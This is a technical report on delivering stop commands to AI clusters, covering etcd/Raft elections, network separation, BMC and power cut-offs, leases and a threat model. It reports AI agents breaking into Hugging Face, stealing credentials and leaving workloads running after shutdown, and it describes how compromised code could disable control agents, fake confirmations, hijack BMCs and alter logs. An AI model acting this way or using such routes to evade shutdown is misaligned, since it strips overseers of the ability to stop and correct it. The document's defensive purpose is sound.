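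The leader also sends regular heartbeats, which are the same kind of message with no orders in them. Each follower has a timer that restarts whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the timer runs out, the follower treats the leader as failed and asks the other servers to elect it as the new leader. It needs three votes out of five, and a server won't vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. At least one of any three voters has the committed pause order, so a candidate without the order can't win.

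Under Raft, late messages cannot make the servers disagree about a committed order, but they can stop the servers from committing a new one. *From Consensus to Chaos* (2026) explains that network delay or a broken link can start an election while the leader is still running.

### The timing condition

Ongaro and Ousterhout give a condition for keeping a steady leader:

broadcast time ≪ election timeout ≪ mean time between failures

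The broadcast time is how long a server takes to message all the others and get their replies. It should be about a tenth of the election timeout, so that heartbeats arrive well before the timers run out. The election timeout should be hundreds or thousands of times shorter than a server's average time between crashes, because the group can't accept orders for roughly one election timeout after its leader crashes.

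The second half of the condition is easy to meet. Shiozaki and Nakamura (2025), in *Dynamic Tuning of Election Parameters for Timely Leader Failover*, stopped the leader of a five-server etcd group 1,000 times. With etcd's default settings, the group detected the failure after an average of 1,171 milliseconds and had a new leader after 1,420 milliseconds. If a leader crashed every six months, the group would be without one for about three seconds a year.

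Timely replication depends partly on the network. etcd's *Configuration options* gives a default heartbeat interval of 100 milliseconds and a default election timeout of 1,000 milliseconds. etcd's *Tuning* recommends an election timeout of at least ten times the round trip between servers, so the default allows for round trips of up to 100 milliseconds. Ongaro and Ousterhout expect a broadcast to take 0.5 to 20 milliseconds, depending mostly on how fast the servers can write to disk.

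### How much delay starts an election?

If a heartbeat joins the end of a queue that fills a switch's 64 megabytes of memory (512 million bits), it waits about 1.3 milliseconds on a 400-gigabit port. On a 1-gigabit port, it waits 512 milliseconds, more than half the election timeout.

Even the longer delay doesn't start an election by itself. If the queue filled just after one heartbeat got through, the next would arrive 612 milliseconds later. After that, heartbeats would arrive every 100 milliseconds again, each delayed by about half a second. The group would keep its leader, but every order would take at least half a second longer to commit. Two such queues in a row would stretch the gap to 1,124 milliseconds, long enough to start an election.

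Lost packets are worse because etcd sends heartbeats over TCP, which delivers data in order, so later heartbeats have to wait for a missing one to be resent. With the retry times assumed earlier for a stop command, two losses in a row delay a heartbeat by 600 milliseconds, and three delay it by 1,400 milliseconds.

| Event | Longest gap between heartbeats | Can it outlast a 1,000 ms timeout? |
|---|---|---|
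| Full 64 MB queue at 400 Gb/s | About 101 ms | No |
| Full 64 MB queue at 1 Gb/s | 612 ms | No |
| Two full queues in a row at 1 Gb/s | 1,124 ms | Yes |
| Two lost transmissions | 700 ms | No |
| Three lost transmissions | 1,500 ms | Yes |

The gaps include the 100 milliseconds since the previous heartbeat but exclude the time packets spend on the cable. The retry times apply to a link that drops every packet for over half a second. If some packets get through, TCP can often detect the loss and resend sooner.

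Two features of etcd make needless elections less likely than the table suggests. Each server adds a random amount to its timeout so that several followers don't become candidates at once. In Shiozaki and Nakamura's crash tests, the timers averaged 1,454 milliseconds. etcd also holds a trial vote, called a pre-vote, before each election. A server approves a candidate in the pre-vote only if its own timer has run out too, so one follower on a bad link can't start an election. Congestion at the leader's port is more dangerous because it delays the heartbeats to every follower.

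Operators can also lengthen the timeout. OpenDev's *Increase etcd timeouts* describes a project that raised the heartbeat interval to 500 milliseconds and the election timeout to 5,000 so that etcd would tolerate slow networks and disks. If the sender kept doubling its waits, five lost transmissions would then trigger an election instead of three. But as *BALLAST* (2025) points out, a longer timeout also slows every recovery from a real crash. For a group that mainly accepts stop orders from people, avoiding needless elections is well worth five seconds without a leader.

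Shortening the timeout is riskier. Shiozaki and Nakamura raised the round-trip time from 50 to 500 milliseconds for a minute. A group with the default settings kept its leader throughout, while a group with settings ten times shorter had no leader for the whole minute. Their program, Dynatune, adjusts the timeout to the measured delay and triggered no elections in the same test. It also cut the average time without a leader after a crash from 1,420 to 777 milliseconds, which matters more to a busy database than to a person ordering a pause.

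Slow disks can delay replication even on a fast network. An etcd server must write each order to disk before confirming it, and other programs using the disk can make the server miss heartbeats, according to etcd's documentation. An operator should therefore keep activity logs off the disks that hold the control group's state.

### What a needless election does to a pause command

If an election begins after the leader has received a pause order but before it has committed the order, etcd may abort the order, and it doesn't notify the sender when it does. The operator's tool eventually times out, and the operator can't tell from the timeout whether the pause took effect.

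If a majority of servers had stored the order in time to commit it, the order survives. If only a minority had stored it, a newly elected leader that has the order will finish copying it, but one that doesn't may overwrite it. If the old leader hadn't sent the order to any other server, it will probably be lost.

The tool should resend the order under the same number so the control servers can ignore duplicates. Without a number, a late copy could pause a job that a colleague had since checked and resumed. The tool should also show the operator that the pause is unconfirmed. In Shiozaki and Nakamura's tests, the election took an average of about 250 milliseconds once the group had detected the failure, so a single needless election adds little delay if the tool tries again, but repeated elections can block every attempt.

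After etcd commits an order, control agents still have to receive it. They can subscribe to changes in etcd, and a notification normally arrives within about 10 milliseconds. But etcd sets no upper limit on the delay, and in an unhealthy group the notification may never arrive. An agent is safer if it also checks for orders at regular intervals, provided it uses etcd's default reads, which need a quorum. Etcd's faster reads can return old data, so an agent using them might keep a job running because it read a copy from before the pause.

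### Separate addresses for replication in etcd

An etcd server listens for other members of its group at one address and for clients at another, so an operator can put the two kinds of traffic on different network cards. By default, etcd uses port 2380 for members and port 2379 for clients, and each side can have its own certificates. In the plan for 2,048 nodes, replication would need one more small block of fixed addresses, which the control agents would not be allowed to reach.

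etcd doesn't require members to prove their identity with a certificate by default, although it recommends turning this on to block forged members. Separate cables don't make the check unnecessary, because a forged vote or heartbeat could disrupt the whole group.

If member and client traffic share a network card, a leader with many clients may be slow to answer its followers. Followers then log that they dropped messages because their sending buffers were full. etcd's documentation suggests giving member traffic priority over client traffic and includes Linux commands for this. As written, the commands put traffic for both ports in the top queue, so etcd's traffic gets priority over other programs' traffic, but member traffic gets no priority over client traffic. To fix this, an operator would need to change the client rules to use the second queue. The commands also affect only packets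 leaving the server where they are run, so the switches need their own priority queues.

Prioritizing replication can keep the leader in place, but it doesn't help clients reach overloaded control servers. A stop order could still be blocked, as OpenAI's fix was in 2024.

### Ceph's two networks

Ceph can also use two networks. Clients and monitors use the public network, called "public" only because clients can reach it. The optional cluster network carries copies of stored data between storage servers, and the heartbeats those servers use to check on each other.

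Ceph's *Network Configuration Reference* describes one network as enough for many deployments, especially with links of 25 gigabits per second or more. It says a second network adds cost and complexity, often for little gain in speed, but makes exceptions for clusters with heavy client traffic and for slow links, such as 1 gigabit per second. An earlier edition said a second network could significantly improve performance. Links have become much faster since then, which probably explains the change.

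Ceph's advice is sensible for speed, and the delay calculation supports it, since a full queue on a 400-gigabit link delays a heartbeat by about a millisecond. But security is another reason to separate replication. Ceph's advice is that the cluster network should preferably be unreachable from the public one, and Red Hat's *Ceph network configuration* recommends a completely separate network as a defence against attack. An operator who expects hostile code on the client network has a better reason to pay for a second network than one who only wants faster storage.

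### Copying activity logs

Activity logs need copies too, but they are far larger than pause orders. Suppose each of 2,048 nodes produces 100 log entries a second, each 1,000 bytes long. Together they send about 1.6 gigabits per second, too much for a 1-gigabit control link. If one log server receives everything and passes it on to two others, it also has to send about 3.3 gigabits per second. Heartbeats on the same links would be delayed or lost.

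The logs should therefore have their own servers, and either their own network or a lower priority than heartbeats. *The Network Is Reliable*, a survey of real network failures, includes a case that supports separate servers. A search cluster at the search company Bonsai split in two after a restart, which led to 20 minutes of unavailability and six hours of degraded service. Bonsai concluded that large clusters should hold leader elections on dedicated machines that don't serve data.

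etcd itself is a poor place for activity logs. Its default storage limit is about 2 gigabytes, which the logs in this example would fill in ten seconds. It also discards old entries from its own log to save space.

#### Keeping the workload from changing the copies

Replication protects logs from crashes but not from deliberate changes. In Raft, a leader may only add to its own log, and it makes followers replace any entries that conflict with that log. Ongaro and Ousterhout assume that servers fail by stopping, not by sending false messages. If a model's code took over the leader of a log group, it could break the first rule and might spread the altered log to the followers (inferred).

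The protection has to come from access permissions. The nodes should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and the log servers should run no jobs and accept no passwords or keys stored on the nodes. Each entry can also include a hash, a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that an altered entry no longer matches the hash in the next one. An intruder with full control of the log servers could recalculate every later hash, so the operator should regularly copy the latest one to another system, such as the control group. One hash per node is small enough to store in etcd.

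Entries are at risk until they leave the node. If the node sends them in batches every ten seconds, code that takes it over can alter up to ten seconds of evidence. The operator can prevent this by making each action wait until a majority of the log servers have stored its entry. At Ongaro and Ousterhout's figure of up to 20 milliseconds, the wait would hardly slow down an agent fetching a web page. But if the log servers fail, every action that waits for them stops too. Requiring the wait is therefore reasonable for tool calls that affect the outside world but too strict for routine temperature readings.

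### When one network fails and the other keeps working

Suppose five control servers replicate over a dedicated switch, and the switch fails. Each server still responds on the client network, so a simple check from the operator's console shows five healthy machines. But the servers can't reach each other, so they have no quorum and can't accept a pause order. If replication and client traffic had shared a single network, the failure would at least have been obvious.

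A leader can also lose its connection to the client network while its heartbeats keep arriving over the replication network, so the followers don't replace it. In Raft as Ongaro and Ousterhout describe it, a follower that receives an order redirects the sender to the leader, which the sender can't reach. A follower can avoid this problem by passing the order to the leader over the replication network.

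Ceph users see a related fault called flapping. Storage servers send each other heartbeats over the cluster network but report to the monitors over the public one. If only the cluster network fails, a server's peers can report it as down while it reports itself as up (inferred). Red Hat's *troubleshooting networking issues* lists flapping and false reports of failure among the effects of network faults. Mahnoosh's *Network Flapping Causing Slow Ops and Freezing VMs* describes slow operations that continued until staff fixed the network, even though the monitors had marked the affected servers as down.

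#### Cloudflare's six-minute fault

Partial faults are harder to handle because some links keep working. Lianza and Snook's *A Byzantine failure in the real world* describes one at Cloudflare, which runs internet services for websites. On 2 November 2020, one of a pair of switches began to drop some of its traffic. Servers would have moved everything to the other switch if the faulty one had failed completely, but it seemed to be working, so they kept sending part of their traffic through it.

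In a three-server etcd group, node 1 lost contact with the leader, node 3, but node 2 could still reach both. Node 1 repeatedly started elections and voted for itself, while node 2 voted for node 3. The elections blocked all changes to the group's data until the switch recovered six minutes later.

By then, an automatic system had replaced the main databases in two clusters because the clusters could not report through etcd that those databases were healthy. Because of a software defect, staff had to wait after each replacement while the system rebuilt the other copies. One of the databases handled logins and had too much load to run without those copies. Cloudflare's customer dashboard and API were impaired for 6 hours and 33 minutes. If an AI cluster's jobs ran on leases stored in a control group, a similar fault could stop healthy jobs (inferred).

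A majority of the servers were running and could communicate throughout, and Ongaro and Ousterhout expect Raft to keep working under those conditions. An analysis on dotat.at notes that their claim implies Raft should tolerate this kind of network fault. Pre-vote would probably have helped, because node 2 was still receiving messages from the leader and would have rejected node 1's pre-vote request. Current versions of etcd enable pre-vote by default, but Lianza and Snook don't mention whether Cloudflare was using it.

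Pre-vote can also prevent recovery when some servers lose contact with each other. *MultiPaxos Made Complete* (2024) describes five servers, four of which can't reach each other but can still reach the fifth. The leader is one of the four, so it can reach only itself and the fifth server, and it can't commit anything without a majority. The group recovers when the fifth server ignores the old leader and votes for another candidate. Under a strict pre-vote rule, the fifth server would not do this, because it still receives the leader's heartbeats (inferred). The leader therefore also needs to step down when it loses contact with a majority.

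Cloudflare is testing a more radical solution, an experimental service called Meerkat. *Introducing Meerkat* (Larisch, Halley and Leite) reports that the company has had several incidents caused by unavailable leaders. Meerkat lets any server commit a change, so no timeout can halt progress. This requires more messages, and a change usually takes one round trip through the preferred server and three through any other. Cloudflare has tested Meerkat with up to 50 servers around the world but does not yet use it in production. It is designed for more than 330 data centres with unpredictable links between them. Delays are much steadier for a control group inside one building, so for now etcd's longer record matters more there than Meerkat's resilience.

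#### Reducing the risk

The operator's health check should commit a harmless change through the group's client address, because a simple reply from each server doesn't show that the group has a quorum. Running the check through each server in turn would also reveal a leader that clients can't reach.

A second replication switch protects against the complete failure of the first, and Ceph recommends connecting servers to redundant switches. But Cloudflare's servers kept using a faulty switch even though Cloudflare had two. The operator therefore needs to measure packet loss on each link and remove a bad link even if it still seems to be up.

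Replication traffic could also fall back to the client network when its own network fails. Heartbeats and pause orders are small enough to fit, and certificates would stop other machines from posing as members. The operator would lose some separation during the fault but could still stop a job.

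## How does a stop command reach a machine when the main network has failed?

A stop command can reach a machine through any path that doesn't depend on the failed network, such as a separate cable to its baseboard management controller (BMC), its power unit or a working switch. If no such path exists, only a rule already stored on the machine can stop it. One such rule is a lease, which allows the machine to run for a short time and halts it if nobody renews the lease.

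### Cancelling or pausing the job

The gentlest method is to cancel the job through a scheduler such as Slurm. Slurm first resumes any suspended parts of the job, then sends its programs a signal to finish. If they are still running after a set delay, Slurm sends a kill signal, which makes the operating system end them. A training program can use the delay to save its state. The operator has to cancel the whole job, because cancelling one step doesn't end it.

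Cancellation needs the scheduler, the in-band network and the node's operating system, so it is usually the first method to fail in a network outage. Even if the command arrives, the outage may keep it from working, because a program waiting for a file on a network file system can stop responding to signals. *Job not ending with signals*, a support ticket from SchedMD, the company that develops the Slurm scheduler, describes this happening on a GPU node in 2022. Slurm kept trying to kill the job for a while, then recorded it as terminated. In such cases Slurm also drains the node, meaning it sends no new jobs there. A reply to Xaver in the August 2026 mailing-list thread *cgroup/v2* describes the same problem and adds that staff must return the node to service by hand, even if the stuck program eventually ends.

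The scheduler's records can therefore show a job as over while one of its programs is still in memory. The program does no work while it waits for the file (inferred), but the operator can't tell from those records whether it has ended.

A control agent on the node can pause a job without the scheduler, as long as the control network and the node's operating system still work. It can freeze the job's programs and leave their memory intact, so staff can examine the job or resume it later. Freezing one node also stalls the rest of a training job, because the other nodes wait for that node's gradients (inferred). But code that has taken over the node can disable the agent or send a false confirmation.

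### Cutting the power

A power command to the BMC doesn't need the node's operating system. Redfish is a standard for sending these commands as web requests. According to *DSP0266 1.19.0*, DMTF, the industry group behind Redfish, first designed it for servers, then extended it to most data-centre equipment and to both in-band and out-of-band access. So a server that supports Redfish may still receive its commands over the main network.

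To switch off node 1,500 in the earlier address plan, a control server would send a request to 10.10.5.220 and specify a type of reset. Geissler (2020), in *OpenBMC State Management and External Interfaces*, lists the types and proposes how OpenBMC, open-source software for BMCs, should handle them. Four are relevant to stopping a model:

- GracefulShutdown shuts the operating system down cleanly before switching off the power, so the operating system has to cooperate.
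- Nmi interrupts the processors, which typically makes the operating system save diagnostic data and halt. This could preserve evidence, but code that controls the operating system might prevent it (inferred).
- ForceOff cuts the power immediately.
- PowerCycle switches the machine off and on again. If the machine was running, it starts up again, so this is the wrong choice for stopping a model.

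A machine may still be on after its BMC accepts a request to turn it off. Lenovo's manual page *POST* tells administrators to wait five seconds and then check the power state. OpenBMC's tests for ForceOff are stricter. They check that the BMC still works and reports that the power is off, and that nobody can reach the main system or log in to it.

ForceOff erases the node's memory but not its disks. It needs a working BMC, a network path to it, and a password or key that the control server can use without a remote login service. Code that had taken over the BMC could block the command.

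If the BMC doesn't respond, the operator can switch off the node's outlet on a power distribution unit. Red Hat's *Fencing Overview* describes these units, which have many outlets and can cut power to individual machines. The unit needs its own working network connection, and the operator needs an accurate record of which outlets feed which node. A node with two power supplies keeps running unless the operator cuts power to both. If several machines share power supplies, the operator may have to stop them all (inferred). Switching off the outlet also turns off the BMC, so the operator has to use the power distribution unit's readings to confirm that the node is off.

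### Cutting the network

The operator can also disable the switch ports that connect the node, which stops it from exchanging data through them. Unlike a power cut, this doesn't erase the node's memory, but code on the node can still compute and delete local evidence.

Disabling one port is rarely enough. In NVIDIA's GB200 SuperPOD, each node has eight high-speed network ports as well as its NVLink connections. Closing only the two in-band ports would block tool calls but let the node keep exchanging gradients (inferred). Operators should leave the BMC's port open in case they need to power off the node later. The switch must also be able to receive commands, which may be impossible if it crashed in the outage.

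An operator who can't reach the machine may still be able to cut it off from the services it uses. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks an agent's credentials and can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account. MuleSoft claims that the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But blocking credentials wouldn't stop a job that doesn't need them, such as training on data already in the cluster (inferred).

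| Method | What must still work | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler cancellation | Scheduler, in-band network, operating system | Work since the last save, unless the job saves before it ends |
| Control agent | Control network, operating system, an agent that code hasn't tampered with | Nothing if the agent freezes the job |
| BMC power-off | BMC, path to it, stored credentials | Everything in memory |
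| Switched power unit | Power unit, path to it, record of outlets | Everything in memory, and the BMC |
| Disabled switch ports | Switches, path to their management ports | Contact with the node through those ports |

### How high-availability clusters confirm a stop

Operators of databases and other important services have long needed to know whether an unresponsive machine has stopped. Many use Pacemaker, a program that moves a service to another machine when the first one fails. Suppose machine B stops receiving messages from machine A, which runs a database. Like the pair of control servers described earlier, B can't detect whether A has crashed or only the link between them has failed. If B starts a second copy of the database while A is still writing to a shared disk, the two copies can corrupt the data.

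ClusterLabs, the community behind the cluster-management software Pacemaker, warns that an unresponsive machine may still be accessing data. Pacemaker therefore fences the machine before another takes over its work. Fencing cuts off a machine's power, or its access to something it needs, without needing the machine to respond.

Debian's *fencing.rst*, a chapter from the manual for Pacemaker 3.0.1, sets three requirements for fencing devices. They must not use the cluster's own network, because they have to work when that network fails. At least one device must have a different power source from the machine it controls. Otherwise, a power cut to the machine would also disable the device, and the cluster couldn't distinguish a dead machine from a disconnected one. The devices must also work when the machine is malfunctioning. According to the manual, logging in to a machine and telling it to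 shut down is therefore suitable only for tests.

By these standards, an AI operator can't rely on the scheduler or a control agent to guarantee a stop. A BMC that shares its server's power isn't enough either, but a BMC combined with a switched power unit could be enough. NVIDIA's GB200 design only partly meets the network requirement, because its out-of-band network shares its larger switches with in-band traffic.

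Under Pacemaker's default settings, a confirmed stop can take more than a minute. Red Hat's *Fencing*, an older edition of the same chapter, gives a time limit of one minute for fencing started by the cluster and two minutes for fencing started by an administrator. Pacemaker generally adds 20 percent, raising the limits to 72 and 144 seconds. Retries count toward the same limit, so Pacemaker won't try again if the first attempt uses all of it. Each fencing device handles one action at a time by default, so if one power unit served 20 nodes and each action took five seconds, stopping them all would take 100 seconds.

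Pacemaker normally requires a quorum before it fences a machine that has lost contact with the group, but an administrator can order fencing without one. Operators of AI clusters would need a similar exception so that staff could still send power-off commands directly to the BMCs if the control servers lost their quorum.

Pacemaker fences a machine so that its work can safely restart elsewhere, while an AI operator may want the work to end. A scheduler that treats a powered-off node as broken might restart the job on another node (inferred). The operator therefore has to block the job as well as stop the machine.

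### Should a machine stop when its control servers go silent?

A machine that has lost contact with its control servers can keep running or stop itself. Stopping protects against a harmful job that nobody can reach, but it also means a fault in the control network can interrupt customers' work and long jobs that were running normally.

Machines in high-availability clusters can already stop themselves. SUSE's *Configuring Node Fencing in a High Availability Cluster* describes a method that relies only on each machine's watchdog, a timer that resets the machine unless software keeps restarting the timer. Pacemaker also has tickets, which are permissions to run a service. An administrator can have Pacemaker fence a machine that loses its ticket.

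A lease works similarly, with a built-in expiry time. Suppose a node gets a 60-second lease and renews it every 20 seconds. Its clock may be off by 1 percent, and it needs 10 seconds to halt. The node counts the 60 seconds from when it requests a renewal, so a slow reply can't extend the lease.

If the clock runs slow, the node measures 60 seconds while 60.6 seconds actually pass. It then takes 10 seconds to halt:

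60 × 1.01 + 10 = 70.6 seconds

The node therefore stops at most 70.6 seconds after its last renewal. After that time, the control server can treat the node as stopped even if it has received no confirmation. The server should wait about 71.3 seconds to allow for a 1 percent error in the server's clock. This works only if the lease mechanism on the node is intact.

The lease also limits how long a control outage healthy nodes can survive. In the worst case, the outage begins just before a node is due to renew, when its lease has 40 seconds left:

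60 − 20 = 40 seconds

An outage of just over 40 seconds can therefore cause some healthy nodes to stop. If a node's clock ran 1 percent fast, the limit would be 39.6 seconds. Both figures assume that a node keeps retrying after a failed renewal. If it instead waited 20 seconds between attempts, an outage of just over 20 seconds could block two attempts, and the third would come just as the lease expired.

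Nodes that renewed their leases just before the outage would last almost 60 seconds, but this wouldn't help a large training job much. IBM's 768-GPU job ran on 96 nodes. If their renewals were spread evenly over 20 seconds, a lease would expire about every 0.2 seconds once the outage passed 40 seconds. The whole job would stall soon after the first node stopped.

The job must also be unable to interfere with the lease. Code that controls the operating system could disable a lease program running there, so a BMC, DPU or watchdog would be a better place to enforce the lease. The node must require a new lease after a restart, or the job might resume after a watchdog resets the machine.

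The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should require valid authorisation to run. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist but would need protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. However, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives hardware-enabled controls on AI chips its lowest grade for technical readiness. Operators who want authorisation leases now would have to build them from parts outside the chip.

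### What leases would cost a long training run

A lease that ends in a power cut would erase all work since the last save. If IBM's job had saved its state every three hours, each unplanned stop would have wasted an average of 1.5 hours on 768 GPUs, or 1,152 GPU-hours. Six stops during the 46-day job would have wasted 6,912 GPU-hours, about 0.8 percent of the total. The operator would also have lost time waiting for control to return and restarting the job.

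If control outages are rare, that is a small loss for a run that might be dangerous. Daily outages would waste about 6 percent of the run, giving the operator a strong reason to lengthen or disable the lease. A reliable control network therefore makes strict leases more practical.

Saving the job before it stops would reduce the waste but delay the stop. At the AMD cluster's storage speed, a node needs about 40 seconds to write a one-terabyte checkpoint. If the node took 40 seconds to halt instead of 10, it would stop up to 100.6 seconds after its last renewal. The storage network may also be down. Freezing the job in memory is faster and doesn't need storage, but the operator would have to rely on software that the job might have compromised.

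A much longer lease would avoid most unnecessary stops. But a lease long enough to keep jobs running through the first 80 minutes of OpenAI's 2024 outage could also have let a harmful job run unsupervised for that long.

The better compromise is to respond in stages and give shorter leases to jobs that could do more harm. An agent that can act on outside systems could lose its tools and internet access after a minute without a control signal, while its programs stay paused in memory. A training job without outside access could continue for longer. The lease is harder to set for a service that many customers depend on, because a short control failure could interrupt all of them at once.

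### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then introduced stricter rules for stopping its models, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags suspicious activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

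The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, it covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

The rule makes stopping the default when people are uncertain, but someone still has to respond to the page. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds within a short time. It is also building tools to halt tests across the company by agent, workload or type of test. According to Axios, OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

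OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors for the released model that automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. They stop individual tasks, which doesn't require powering off a machine. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action before continuing, while a task running through the API stops. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agents.

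Neither OpenAI's August post nor Axios' account of autonomous shutdown specifies which network carries a pause command. If the command goes through Kubernetes, it could fail in an outage like the one in 2024, no matter how quickly the teams decide to pause.

#### Detection time and network delay

If OpenAI used both 30-minute periods in full, the order to pause would come an hour after the first sign of trouble. A congested network takes far less time than that to deliver the order.

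| Cause of delay | Time |
|---|---|
| One full switch queue | About 5 milliseconds |
| Three lost transmissions | 1.4 seconds |
| Lenovo's wait before checking a power command | 5 seconds |
| Expiry of the 60-second lease, including halting | Up to 70.6 seconds |
| Both periods in OpenAI's August rule | Up to 60 minutes |
| First alert on 19 July to first stops | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The last row comes from OpenAI's timeline of the July incident. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents stole credentials and took control of a machine in one of OpenAI's own clusters. After stopping the tests, staff still had to remove 22 administrator accounts and end six Kubernetes workloads that models had created, which they did early the next day. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family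 of models responsible, but it found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and that OpenAI failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI believes its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that assessment after it knew what to look for.

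A monitor that misses an attack doesn't trigger a stop command. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one 10 times. Only 8 of the attacks were caught all 10 times, and 20 were never caught.

Operators who want faster stops should therefore speed up detection and decisions before trying to save milliseconds on the network. This advice doesn't apply to network failures, which can last for hours and block an order completely. If a monitor could autonomously detect an attack and order a stop within one second, three lost transmissions would more than double the time before the command arrived.

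## Who or what could cross the separation?

The easiest way to block a stop command is usually through a machine that both networks already reach, such as a server's BMC, an administrator's computer or a shared login server. An attacker seldom has to defeat the cables, labels and filters between the networks, so the strength of the separation depends mostly on these shared machines. The BMC needs the most care because operators use it when a node's main system has failed, and researchers have been finding serious flaws in BMCs since 2013.

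### What needs protecting

A threat model starts with what someone might attack, which on a control network means commands, alerts, logs and keys. Commands must arrive, and outsiders must not be able to forge them. Alerts must arrive while staff can still act on them. Nobody should be able to change a log entry after a node has sent it. Keys, which include passwords and certificates, must stay secret.

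A control server's keys should have the strongest protection, since anyone who holds them can forge commands to every node that trusts the server. If someone steals the keys, separate cables help only if they prevent the thief from reaching those nodes.

Forging a power-off command and blocking one cause different harms. Staff soon notice a forged command because machines stop and work is lost, but they may not discover that commands are blocked until they need to shut machines down.

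### Who could cross, and where

The table gives likely entry points for each actor, not every possible one.

| Actor | Entry point | Assets at risk | Possible consequence | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | A BMC on the internet, or an administrator's stolen password | Commands, keys | Extortion by switching machines off; access that survives reinstallation | No internet route to BMCs; dedicated administrators' machines; a second login factor |
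| Another tenant | The BMC of a rented server, or a shared network card | Commands, keys | Access to neighbours or to the server's next customer | No link from server to BMC; firmware checks between customers |
| Insider | A valid login, or access to the building | All four | Withheld orders, deleted evidence | Narrow permissions; two people for risky changes; logs that staff can't alter |
| Supplier | Firmware, spare parts, remote support | Commands, keys | The same flaw in every machine | Signed firmware; updates in stages; a backup path from another supplier |
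| Faulty job | Shared links, disks and control servers | Commands, alerts | Late commands, lost alerts | Rate limits; reserved capacity; separate network cards |
| Model acting beyond its authority | The node's operating system, or credentials for tools | Alerts, logs, keys | A false all-clear; access to other systems | Filters outside the node; few keys on the node; measurements from outside |

Five of the six outages described earlier had no known attacker, which is why a faulty job belongs in the table beside hostile people.

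Insiders are the hardest to keep out because their access is legitimate. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a list of measures for AI developers, recommends giving each role only the permissions it needs, letting only authorised staff start or change training, and keeping log backups that nobody can alter. An operator could also require two people to disable a monitor or resume a paused job. One person should be able to order a stop, because otherwise an insider could block it by withholding approval.

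A tenant who rents a whole server and a model whose code has taken over a node both start with full control of one machine's operating system. Cloud companies have long defended against hostile tenants, so their methods are a good guide for operators worried about models. AI models acted outside their intended limits several times in 2026, including during internal use, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes.

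### The BMC's links to its own server

A BMC has several links to its server besides its network connection. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a presentation for the Black Hat security conference, describes five. Three let the server's main system reconfigure the BMC or change its memory. The other two let the BMC supply software that the server runs at startup, or read and change the server's memory. Neither end of these links authenticates the other, so on some servers an administrator of the main system can change the BMC's accounts without a BMC password.

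Code that controls the operating system may be able to take over the BMC from inside the server (inferred). The BMC could then ignore a power-off command and report that the node was off. It could also send traffic to other BMCs over the management network. This weakens the case for relying on a BMC to stop a compromised node.

runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, from the company that Moore founded, says that "network segmentation means nothing when the bridge is a PCIe bus", which is a connection inside the server. That is too strong, because network filters still limit what a compromised BMC can reach next. Moore's own recommendations include putting each BMC on a separate VLAN where possible.

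The most direct defence is to disable the link from the main system to the BMC. Moore reports that companies renting out whole servers do this. Disabling the link may stop programs on the node from reading temperatures and fan speeds through the BMC, so the control servers would have to collect those readings over the management network instead (inferred).

Operators should also stop BMCs from communicating with each other. The earlier address plan put 2,048 of them in one subnet, where traffic between neighbours doesn't pass through the router and so can't be filtered there. Giving each BMC its own VLAN would fit within the usual limit of 4,094, but a switch setting that lets each BMC reach only the router is easier to maintain.

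Moore's first recommendation is to turn off IPMI, the older protocol for commanding BMCs, and use only Redfish. NVIDIA's SuperPOD design carries IPMI traffic on its out-of-band network, so an operator would need to check that every power command works over Redfish before making the change.

GPU servers can have another management controller behind the BMC, such as the one on NVIDIA's HGX boards, which hold the GPUs. GCVE (2025), a public database of security flaws, lists a March 2025 flaw that could let a BMC administrator become an administrator of the HGX controller on eight-GPU Hopper servers. In September, GCVE (2025) listed the same kind of flaw for GB200, GB300 and B300 servers. Operators therefore shouldn't count on the GPU board's controller as a second barrier if an attacker takes over the BMC.

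### The evidence on BMC flaws

*Illuminating the Security Issues with Lights-Out Server Management* (Bonkoski and Halderman, 2013) describes a University of Michigan study that found a serious weakness in a Supermicro BMC. A check of the manufacturer's other firmware, which the researchers called cursory, suggested that 30 of 64 images were vulnerable. An internet scan found more than 100,000 BMCs from several manufacturers. The researchers also warned that control of either the BMC or its server could lead to control of the other. It was unclear at the time whether attackers were using such flaws.

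That study's findings about particular products are now out of date, but its warning about the two-way link still applies. The US government alert *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)* (US-CERT, July 2013) said that many devices had a default setting that let people bypass the login, and told administrators to disable that setting.

Ten years later, many organisations still neglected the basics. In joint guidance on BMCs published in June 2023, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that organisations often overlooked strong passwords, firmware updates and network separation (CISA, 2023). Neal Ziring, the NSA's technical director for cybersecurity, made a similar complaint about BMC security in general (NSA, 2023).

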